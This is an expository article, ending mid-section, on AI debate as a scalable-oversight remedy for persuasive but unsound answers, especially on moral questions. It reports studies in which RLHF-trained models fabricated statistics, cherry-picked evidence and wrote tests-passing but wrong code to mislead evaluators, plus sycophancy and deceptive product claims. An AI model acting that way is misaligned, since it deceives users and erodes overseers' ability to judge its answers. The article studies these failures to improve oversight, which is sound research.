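# AI debate as a remedy for persuasive but unsound answers on value questions

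## What fault is debate meant to cure, and how does it work?

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a line of research on how people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do.

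Developers train chatbots largely on human approval, so a chatbot can get better at convincing people without getting better at being right. Debate is meant to correct this fault. Later events sometimes expose a chatbot's errors, but seldom on moral and philosophical questions, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check against. A remedy would be most useful on these questions, but they are also where it is hardest to check that a remedy works.

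### Training on approval

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare or grade a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those grades, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much. They then adjust the original model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model. A capable language model can also replace the human raters. This is much cheaper, though according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) it has many of the same problems. The term "approval-based training" covers both versions.

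Training on human ratings does not check whether an answer is true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a hurried rater judges it, and how the reward model predicts the rater will judge it. Training directly raises only the predicted rating. As long as raters judge well, correctness should rise too. But people overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The reward model learns these tendencies from the ratings, and training then favours answers that appeal to them. None of this requires an intention to deceive. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), point out that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people say are best.

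OpenAI ran into a version of the problem with an update to its GPT-4o model, released on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users even when this meant validating their doubts or urging them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

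### More convincing, no more correct

Wen and colleagues measured how far human approval of a model's answers can diverge from their correctness. They trained two language models, both small by 2024 standards, with a standard RLHF pipeline. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the passage answers, with the text in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could score the models and the people separately.

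Training barely changed how often the models were correct. It changed the evaluators' verdicts a good deal:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
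| Passages, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column matters most. Evaluators accepted somewhat under half of the untrained model's wrong answers about passages, and about two thirds or more of the trained model's. The untrained model often undermined itself, for instance by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. The trained model argued consistently, cherry-picked quotations and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed every test the evaluators thought to write but still failed the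 full set.

The evaluators had not reduced their effort. They used their full three minutes on the passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. One limitation is that the programming reward was only a proxy for human ratings, though it agreed with them nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. The researchers also did not vary the evaluators' skill, so the size of the effect on an expert without time pressure is unknown.

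More recently, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested a reward for persuasion that was not meant to measure correctness. They had small models play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials, with a fixed list of evidence, and rewarded them almost entirely for how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most closely associated with a change in the juror's belief, but so were some honest ones, including plain appeals to logic, and a reward for changing beliefs does not distinguish between the two.

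Debate is meant to correct answers that are persuasive but unsound. An argument is persuasive if it convinces the person who hears it. It is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true or, where people dispute their truth, survive informed criticism. Many arguments are both, which is why approval works as a training signal at all.

Techniques that make a model more persuasive to human listeners can also make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of about 467,000 of the models' claims. In one technique, which resembles approval-based training, the researchers generated at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would change the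 listener's mind most. On openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence reduced accuracy more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under others.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive, so it would be wrong to conclude that falsehoods persuade better. The sheer number of claims seemed to be what persuaded people. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model packing in facts may eventually run out of reliable ones and keep making claims anyway.

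### Why a value question hides the fault

Hackenburg and colleagues could check whether a claim about tax revenue was accurate, but not whether the tax was fair. Whether a tax is fair is a value question, which means it asks what is good, right or worth wanting, and facts alone do not settle it. Many value questions are also "conceptual questions", a term Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* for questions where people have no correct answer within reach and no agreed method for finding one, but can still make progress by weighing arguments.

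Without the answer key, Wen and colleagues' experiment could not have measured error rates. It would have produced only the approval figures, which went up, so the model would have looked to a developer as if it were improving.

Factual mistakes sometimes come to light later, as when a program that an evaluator wrongly approved crashes on an input nobody tried. But if a chatbot persuades someone that it is fine to break a promise to a friend, the friend may be hurt and the person may regret it, and neither would prove that the argument was bad, because how much the hurt should count was part of the dispute. A later change of mind would not prove it either, since that could result from another persuasive argument.

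In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models responding to personal dilemmas endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even where the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the quarrel. They still trusted and preferred the flattering model. According to Stanford (2026), where the work was based, participants called the flattering and unflattering models objective at the same rate. The 49% figure compares the models with other people's judgments because no one could supply the right verdict on each quarrel.

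Approval-based training may also do more harm when no known fact contradicts the pleasing answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied shopping assistants that had to say whether a cheap product had a feature the customer wanted. When an assistant knew the feature was missing, it claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A missing product detail is very different from a moral question, and somebody could always look the detail up. Still, the assistants gave the pleasing answer most often when they knew nothing that contradicted it, and on a value question there may be no such fact for anyone to know.

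### The rules of the game

Debate does not supply the missing answer key. It supplies an opponent with a reason to look for flaws and the ability to find them. Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
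4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses.

For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction to the judge along the lines of rewarding whoever said the most useful true thing. Developers would then train the debaters by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system improves by playing huge numbers of games against itself. People could not judge that many debates, so a model trained to predict their verdicts would judge most of them. After training, the system can answer at step 2 and skip the debate, since the purpose of the debates is to shape that first answer.

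In step 2, unlike in a school debating contest, nobody assigns the sides. A debater who thinks the opponent's answer is correct may give the same one. Irving and colleagues allowed this because they did not want to train a system explicitly to fool people. Experimenters usually assign one debater the wrong answer instead, to see whether the honest side wins. A debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. The scheme depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

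### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where the judge should go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, opens with Alaska. The judge finds that answer hard to assess on its own, not knowing whether a better one exists. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't thought of that and switches to Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. If Alice has no reply that she thinks would change the judge's mind again, she resigns and Bali wins.

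The judge felt reasonably sure at several points but was missing something each time. The debate therefore continues until a debater who badly wants to win can find nothing more to say, even if the judge feels sure earlier. Alice also may not change her answer. If she had responded to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should have won immediately, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

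The debate leaves out almost everything relevant to the choice, including the beaches and the length of the flight. All the possible arguments form a tree, with a branch for every reply to every point, and a single debate follows one path through it. Irving and Askell describe another path, in which Alice objects that Bali is too hot, Bob answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Alice loses there too. The failure of the objection she actually chose is evidence that the others would have failed as well, but only to the extent that she is good enough at the game to pick the one most likely to succeed.

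In the example, the judge's liking for warmth is a value, but neither debater disputes it. Their disagreement about the passport ends with a fact about processing times.

### Consultancy

To learn whether the opponent helps, researchers need a condition without one. They usually choose consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge may question the consultant before deciding. The researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They also double the consultant's word allowance so that the judge sees as much argument per round as in a debate.

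Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. In both, one person faces a single expert they cannot simply trust, and nobody is there to object. RLHF may produce misleading answers as a side effect, whereas consultancy deliberately assigns the expert a misleading answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, since a user typically reviews one model's answer alone.

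Beating consultancy is therefore encouraging, but it is not a very demanding test. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call consultancy a probably weak baseline, because a real assistant would not argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer, and found that their AI judges believed it equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. A stricter test is whether the judge does better with a debate than with no help.

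Another comparison, double consultancy, comes from Arnesen and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant responds to the other. If debate still does better, the advantage comes from rebuttal and not merely from hearing both sides.

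## What makes an argument sound when the answer is unknown?

In logic, an argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if its premises are also true. "Every planet has rings, Mars is a planet, so Mars has rings" is valid but unsound. *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (Maitzen, 1998) uses "sound" in this sense in a dispute about moral arguments. Applying the definition to a moral argument requires a way to tell whether its moral premises are true, but we can't check whether breaking a promise is wrong the way an astronomer can check whether Mars has rings.

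### Why facts alone do not settle it

One way round the difficulty would be to derive the moral conclusion from factual premises alone. David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining how, and philosophers now use "Hume's law" for the thesis that no valid argument makes that move. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, traces the law to the general principle that a valid argument yields nothing of substance that its premises lacked. If pure logic could derive "we ought to smite the godless" from facts, the same steps would also lead to "we ought to smite the godly". Pigden adds that this isn't specific to morality, since premises that never mention hedgehogs don't yield substantive conclusions about hedgehogs either.

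The meanings of words might let a moral conclusion follow from non-moral premises, even where logic alone does not. "Fritz has no wife" follows from "Fritz is a bachelor" because of what "bachelor" means. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1964 that promises work similarly, so if Smith promised to pay Jones $500, it follows that Smith ought to pay. Pigden sets out an objection by Thomson and Thomson that Smith ought to pay only if nothing outweighs the promise, such as the need of a relative who would be destitute without that $500. Saying that nothing outweighs the promise is itself a moral judgment. Searle's argument therefore had an unstated moral premise, which an opponent in a debate would have good reason to look for.

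Hume's law is still controversial. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* lists many philosophers who have defended some form of it and many who have rejected some form of it, and Elizabeth Anscombe and Arthur Prior are on both lists. Whether or not the law holds, most moral arguments that people make rest on a moral premise, so a judge needs some standard for accepting or rejecting such premises.

### Three standards for a moral premise

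Nobody can apply the most straightforward standard for a sound moral argument, which is truth about an objective morality that holds whatever anybody thinks of it. Under that standard, "sound" would mean the same in ethics as in astronomy. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, take no side on whether such a morality exists, but point out that it is not yet available as a training target. It may also not exist. Noncognitivists hold that moral sentences are typically neither true nor false, and Maitzen has to set that view aside to discuss sound moral arguments. If noncognitivists are right, no argument with a moral premise is sound in the strict sense, so we can't use the word to distinguish a careful moral argument from a manipulative one.

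Irving and Askell's own target is reflective equilibrium, a philosophical term for the state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together after full information and long reflection. Because people are biased, ignorant and short of time, Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one a person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think, and others had pointed out their biases. A moral premise passes if the judge would accept it under those conditions. This standard requires no moral facts beyond the judge's own considered values, and a judge can still be wrong about a value question by giving an answer they would take back on reflection.

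It assumes, however, that reflection leads to a definite answer. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside an "error-prone psychological shell". If Sugden is right, removing the errors need not uncover a consistent set of values. The answer someone reaches might depend on which arguments they heard first, and in a debate the debaters choose the arguments. Irving and Askell accept that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people, but reply that a conversation meant to convince a judge makes sense even if the judge relies on intuition and emotion. They add that it is not obvious that debate works under those conditions.

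They also expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing at reflective equilibrium, so an argument could be sound for one judge and unsound for another. In such cases, they say an AI system should recognise the disagreement and either do something reasonable on every view or leave the matter to further human deliberation. Some decisions can't wait, such as what to do when a car's brakes have failed, but they think most decisions with long-term consequences can.

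A more modest standard is survival of informed criticism. A premise passes if people who know the subject try to refute it and fail. The test doesn't require access to moral facts or an idealised version of the judge, and debate is one way to apply it. Passing is provisional, since a better critic might later refute the premise.

A more serious objection is that people can agree with everything a critic says and still disagree about whether the criticism succeeds. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* models this formally. Each argument promotes a value, each audience ranks the values, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the value promoted by the attacked argument above the one promoted by the attack. Suppose someone argues that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, because segregation deprives minorities of good schools and credit.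 A critic replies that people have a right to choose where they live. The reply fails for an audience that ranks equality above autonomy and succeeds for one with the opposite ranking. More facts about housing may not settle their disagreement.

Even so, people can apply this standard now, unlike objective truth or reflective equilibrium. Researchers can measure how consistently they apply it.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

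Cooper and colleagues have done some of that measuring, in a paper dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026. They studied conceptual questions, and the standard examples are questions about ethics, free will and consciousness. People broadly agree on what would count as finding out whether a chemical causes cancer, so that question is not conceptual, however little is known about the answer. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, mathematicians can try to prove whether a set of requirements for a voting system is consistent, but which requirements the system ought to meet is a conceptual question.

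Cooper and colleagues argue that on such questions people can rate arguments more easily, and with less dispute, than conclusions, especially when they see each argument in context. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that our intuitions about the trolley problem, where someone can sacrifice one person to save several, seem to depend on more than the consequences. He could instead object that utilitarianism has problems when the amount of good is infinite. Few people would claim to know whether utilitarianism is correct, but people on both sides could agree that the trolley objection is more central and always rests on an appeal to intuition. They could also agree that the infinity objection is harder to dispute but nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited the theory to finite cases. Cooper and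 colleagues also point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opponents often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments.

To put the thesis to work they collected short texts arguing for a position, on subjects such as normative ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety, along with critiques of those texts. People rated 951 critiques of 442 positions, and language models had written about half of the critiques. The raters did not see where a critique came from, though they could often guess. They scored each one from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

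- **Centrality:** how much the position depends on the claims under attack.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** whether a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

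The product of strength and centrality measures how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose that, on some position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either one would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance. Disproving X would lower that to 50%, a fall of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about a third. If the critique only makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about one sixth. Unlike textbook soundness, which is all or nothing, these scores come in degrees. That suits moral arguments better, because hardly any of them are proofs.

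Under the rubric, a critique must give a reason. Appealing to authority, for example by saying that most philosophers reject a view, adds no strength, and simply disagreeing adds little.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset is an attempt to break Hume's law:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

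The argument is valid. Its defender says both premises are descriptive, since one is that somebody holds a certain belief and the other is that this person's beliefs are true.

One critique is that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise does contain the word, but only in a report of her opinion. An atheist can agree that a priest believes people ought to fast without thinking that anyone ought to.

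Another critique objects to the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The argument works only if that premise covers her moral beliefs, in which case it implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Anyone who accepts the premise therefore makes a moral commitment. The same three raters scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, released by Anthropic in 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9. It noted in passing that the premise describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content", called this a well-known fallacy and rated the critique's correctness at 1. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. The bad critique resembles a familiar philosophical objection and fails only because it targets the wrong premise,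 but a debater could have won with it if Opus 4 had been the judge.

Philosophers had discussed a very similar argument long before. According to Maitzen, Toomas Karmo considered the premises that Alfie says everyone ought to be sincere and that everything Alfie says is true. Karmo replied, much like the highly rated critique, that if Alfie has made any moral claims, the second premise is itself a moral claim.

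Maitzen objects that Karmo's account gives odd results. By Karmo's test, a sentence is ethical only if some moral codes would make it true and others false. "Capital punishment is morally wrong, and Montreal is south of New York" therefore counts as non-ethical, because the geography makes it false on every code. Yet anyone who asserts it has plainly taken a moral stand. Maitzen also offers a different argument from "is" to "ought". Its premises are that some ethical sentences are true, and that either no ethical sentence is true or torturing babies for fun is wrong. The conclusion is that torturing babies for fun is wrong. Maitzen denies that the either-or premise is an ethical claim, because it would hold even if every moral claim were false. Nelson (2007), in *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics*, also argues against Karmo. Guevara (2008), in *Rebutting formally valid counterexamples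 to the Humean "is-ought" dictum*, rejects counterexamples of this kind but doubts that anyone can be as decisive about Hume's law as either side has tried to be.

The three raters may still have been right. Someone can think that the critique demolishes the Aunt Dahlia argument and still be unsure about Hume's law, which is the sort of case the thesis predicts. But all three gave full marks for strength to a reply that relies on an idea about what makes a premise moral, and specialists disagree about how to state that idea precisely.

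### How far the raters agreed

When raters gave very different scores, they discussed the difference. A rater who had overlooked a point, such as another way to read the position, could add a new rating alongside the original. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique, also reviewed her largest disagreements with the best AI raters.

To see how much agreement this produced, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours in meetings, and for some time in writing. They were told to change a score only because of a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed. The researchers measured the gap between each rater and the group's final average, using a weighted mix of the dimensions on the same 0 to 1 scale. Raters' average gaps ranged from 0.081 to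 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. The later gaps look somewhat smaller than they are because each rater's final scores are part of the final average.

The raters narrowed most of their large disagreements to within 0.3. Many of these disagreements came from different readings of the text or different ideas of how much detail a critique needs. In one case, the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. This is the study's most direct evidence for the thesis, though it is a single case.

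Three disagreements stayed large. One was over a critique of the claim that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be strange to call only one of them unfree to walk. The raters differed on how compelling this comparison was, so Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall while three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Another disagreement was over a critique of the argument for ethnic quotas in housing. The raters disagreed about how far the argument's author had already accounted for people's freedom to choose where they live, and their overall scores for the critique ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

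Raters also had trouble deciding how much of the wider debate to take into account. One position compares choosing a deaf embryo in IVF to deafening a newborn. A critique of it relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find that view plausible at first, but philosophers have strong objections to it, and the critique looks weaker to a rater who counts them. The criterion "survives informed criticism" doesn't settle how much to count, because it doesn't specify how many rounds of reply to consider. In a debate, an opponent who knows the objections can raise them if the debate is long enough, so the judge doesn't have to recall them.

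### How models compared

Cooper and colleagues also tested how well language models could rank critiques. If a model puts two critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper did, its error is zero. If it reverses them, its error is the difference between her two scores, so reversing critiques she rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. If it ties them, its error is half the difference. Random rating gives an average error of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model in the test, scored 0.080, a little under half the random error. GPT-4o scored 0.146, and two small models did no better than chance.

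Extra reasoning before answering hardly helped:

| Model | Error without extended reasoning | Error with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |

These differences are all small compared with the margins of error, which are around 0.02. The researchers guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over. But they found that showing a model worked examples could make it reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes.

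The strongest models in the test date from 2025. Newer and larger models generally did better within each company's range, so the models of late 2026 would probably beat these figures. But the figures may slightly overstate the models' ability. AI-written critiques were mostly weak and the researchers' own long critiques were nearly always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the style. "Error" here means disagreement with Cooper, so anyone who uses an AI judge to score the quality of moral arguments needs to know whose ratings it resembles. On a measure that uses all the dimensions, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208 on the same critiques. GPT-5 was approaching the level of agreement between two colleagues.

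### Agreement or shared taste

Six people produced all 1,458 human ratings in the dataset, and Cooper produced 946 of them. Four of the six wrote the paper, and the other two are thanked in it for discussions. They work on similar problems and probably learned to argue in similar ways. Their agreement might show that some arguments really are better than others, or that the group shares a taste in arguments. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

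The rubric reflects some of that taste. It treats refutation as a fall in the probability that a claim is true, calls for a fairly literal reading, and gives no weight to authority. An analytic philosopher would find most of this natural, but a rater from a religious or legal tradition that counts precedent and authority as reasons might reject parts of it, and so disagree with the scores despite understanding the arguments.

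The problem is common in this kind of research. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets of rated arguments, found that dataset creators often say little about who the raters were. It also found that the raters lack social and demographic diversity, which promotes bias in the datasets and in models trained on them. Recruiting experts does not remove the problem, which also affects debate experiments that use answers experts agree on. Cooper and colleagues at least kept each person's scores separate, so others can see who disagreed about what.

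A better test would recruit people from several philosophical and cultural traditions and have them rate the same critiques without discussing them, then estimate how likely each conclusion is. The thesis is that arguments are easier to agree on than conclusions, but Cooper and colleagues report detailed figures only for arguments. If strangers with opposed moral views agreed much more about the critiques than about the conclusions, shared taste would be a poor explanation for their agreement on the critiques.

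Their case also depends on the thesis that rating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions. They support it by observing that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by building and weighing arguments. This is true, but it doesn't show how to get from the ratings to a verdict. Someone could rate both of Bob's objections to utilitarianism perfectly and still not know whether to give up utilitarianism, because that also depends on how well rival theories hold up and how much weight an intuition about a trolley case deserves. A debate judge has to reach a verdict, because the rules require picking a winner rather than scoring each point.

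## Why should the honest side win, and does that hold for moral questions?

A judge who has to pick a winner can pick the wrong one, so debate needs some reason to expect that the better answer will usually win. Irving and colleagues rest theirs on one claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They don't assume that this is true everywhere, and think only experiments can show whether it holds for a given kind of question. The argument has four premises:

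1. A false answer forces its defender into further false statements, and the opponent can win by exposing any one of them.
2. The debaters can narrow each disagreement to a smaller one.
3. After enough narrowing, the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle correctly.
4. The debaters are strong and evenly matched, so each chooses the line of argument most likely to win.

Given all four, a single debate is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, as in the vacation example.

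*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Irving and colleagues address ability by noting that the same network can play both sides. They hope training will produce truthfulness, but it might not. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to catch lies because neither is lying, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

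### A formula and a count of primes

Irving and colleagues make the argument precise by replacing the human judge with a fixed computer program, H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and both can have unlimited computing power. In the formulas, ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

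| What the judge reads | The answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) | P, questions a computer can answer quickly |
| One statement by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP, questions where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution |
| A statement and Bob's reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one step harder |
| A long exchange | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) | PSPACE |

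If Bob replies only once, Alice wins if she has a statement x that leads H to answer yes whatever Bob says. In a longer debate, she needs a good first statement and then a good response to whatever Bob replies, until the debate ends.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues proved that for every question in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which perfectly played debate gives the right answer. So a judge who can answer only easy questions unaided can referee debates about much harder ones. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since no real system will play perfectly and people aren't programs.

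Their best illustration is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are really 25. The judge can't count them all but can add, and can check whether one number is prime. Alice must say how her 26 divides between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob picks the half where her figure is wrong, she divides that half, and they continue:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
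|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits, Alice has to claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she couldn't avoid including one, because a wrong total can't come from two correct halves. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to. For a range up to a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

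The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the amount a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation. For a circuit of about a billion logic gates, their bound is 33 bits of the debate.

The example about prime numbers works because the total depends on its parts in a known way, and because 91 is composite regardless of how the debaters arrived at it. A moral question may lack one or both of these properties.

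### Six pixels

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its inked pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one named the correct digit while the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing inked pixels, six in all, and could not misreport any of them. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

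The honest debater won much more often when the liar had to commit to a digit before the first pixel. Without that commitment, the liar won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The liar can then start by making the image look like a 3 and switch to an 8 when the opponent's pixels rule out the 3.

The 59.4% and 88.9% figures are not quite comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits with random pixels but between only two in the debates with commitment. The debates were also harder for the honest side in one way, since the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a loss if any succeeded. The debaters were search programs that could query the judge freely, so the result doesn't show how people would judge.

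Most of the lies that worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think they worked because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels. A debater who knew the digit was a 5 could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

### One dose, two patients

Each image had a correct label. We can use an invented moral case to see whether the argument holds without one. A hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. One would gain 40 years of life and the other 10. Alice says the hospital should give the dose to the patient who would gain 40. Bob says it should toss a coin, so that both patients have a chance.

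Bob might start by disputing the forecast. He says that the 40-year estimate comes from patients with healthy kidneys, and this patient's kidneys are failing. Alice replies that the trial included people with kidney failure and that they gained just as much. The judge opens the trial report and reads the figure. This path ends in a fact, so the theory applies here as well as it does to 91.

Bob might instead attack Alice's principle. If she has claimed that a hospital should always save as many years as possible, he can ask about two patients, one who would gain 10 years from the dose and one who would gain 10 years and a day. Under her principle, the second patient gets the dose for the sake of one day, and the judge thinks that is plainly unfair. Bob's question is small and clear enough for the judge to answer at once, and the answer counts against a principle that sounded fine in general.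 But that answer is a moral response, and there is no report to check it against. The judge could be mistaken only by some further standard, such as what they would think after long reflection, and neither debater can produce that during the debate.

A more careful Alice could have claimed only that extra years matter, that an equal chance matters too, and that 30 extra years are enough to outweigh it. Bob agrees that both matter but denies that 30 years are enough. The judge then has to weigh the two, which is almost the question the debate began with. The debaters have corrected a factual error and ruled out a bad principle, but they haven't narrowed the remaining disagreement. They could ask about 20 extra years, or five, to find the point where the judge's answer changes, but the judge would have to weigh the same two considerations each time.

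Real moral disputes mix these kinds of end point. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* stresses that values are entangled with many facts, so debate could do a lot of good just by correcting the facts. It also cites Graham and colleagues' argument that people's political views differ because they give different weights to basic moral considerations. If that is right, well-argued political debates will often end in a weighing of those considerations, where the second premise doesn't help and the third may be false.

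### When the answer depends on the route

In the formula, H reads the whole debate, so its verdict could depend on the debaters' phrasing or on who spoke last. If it did, the formula would still be true or false and one debater would still have a winning strategy, but winning would no longer be a sign that the debater was right.

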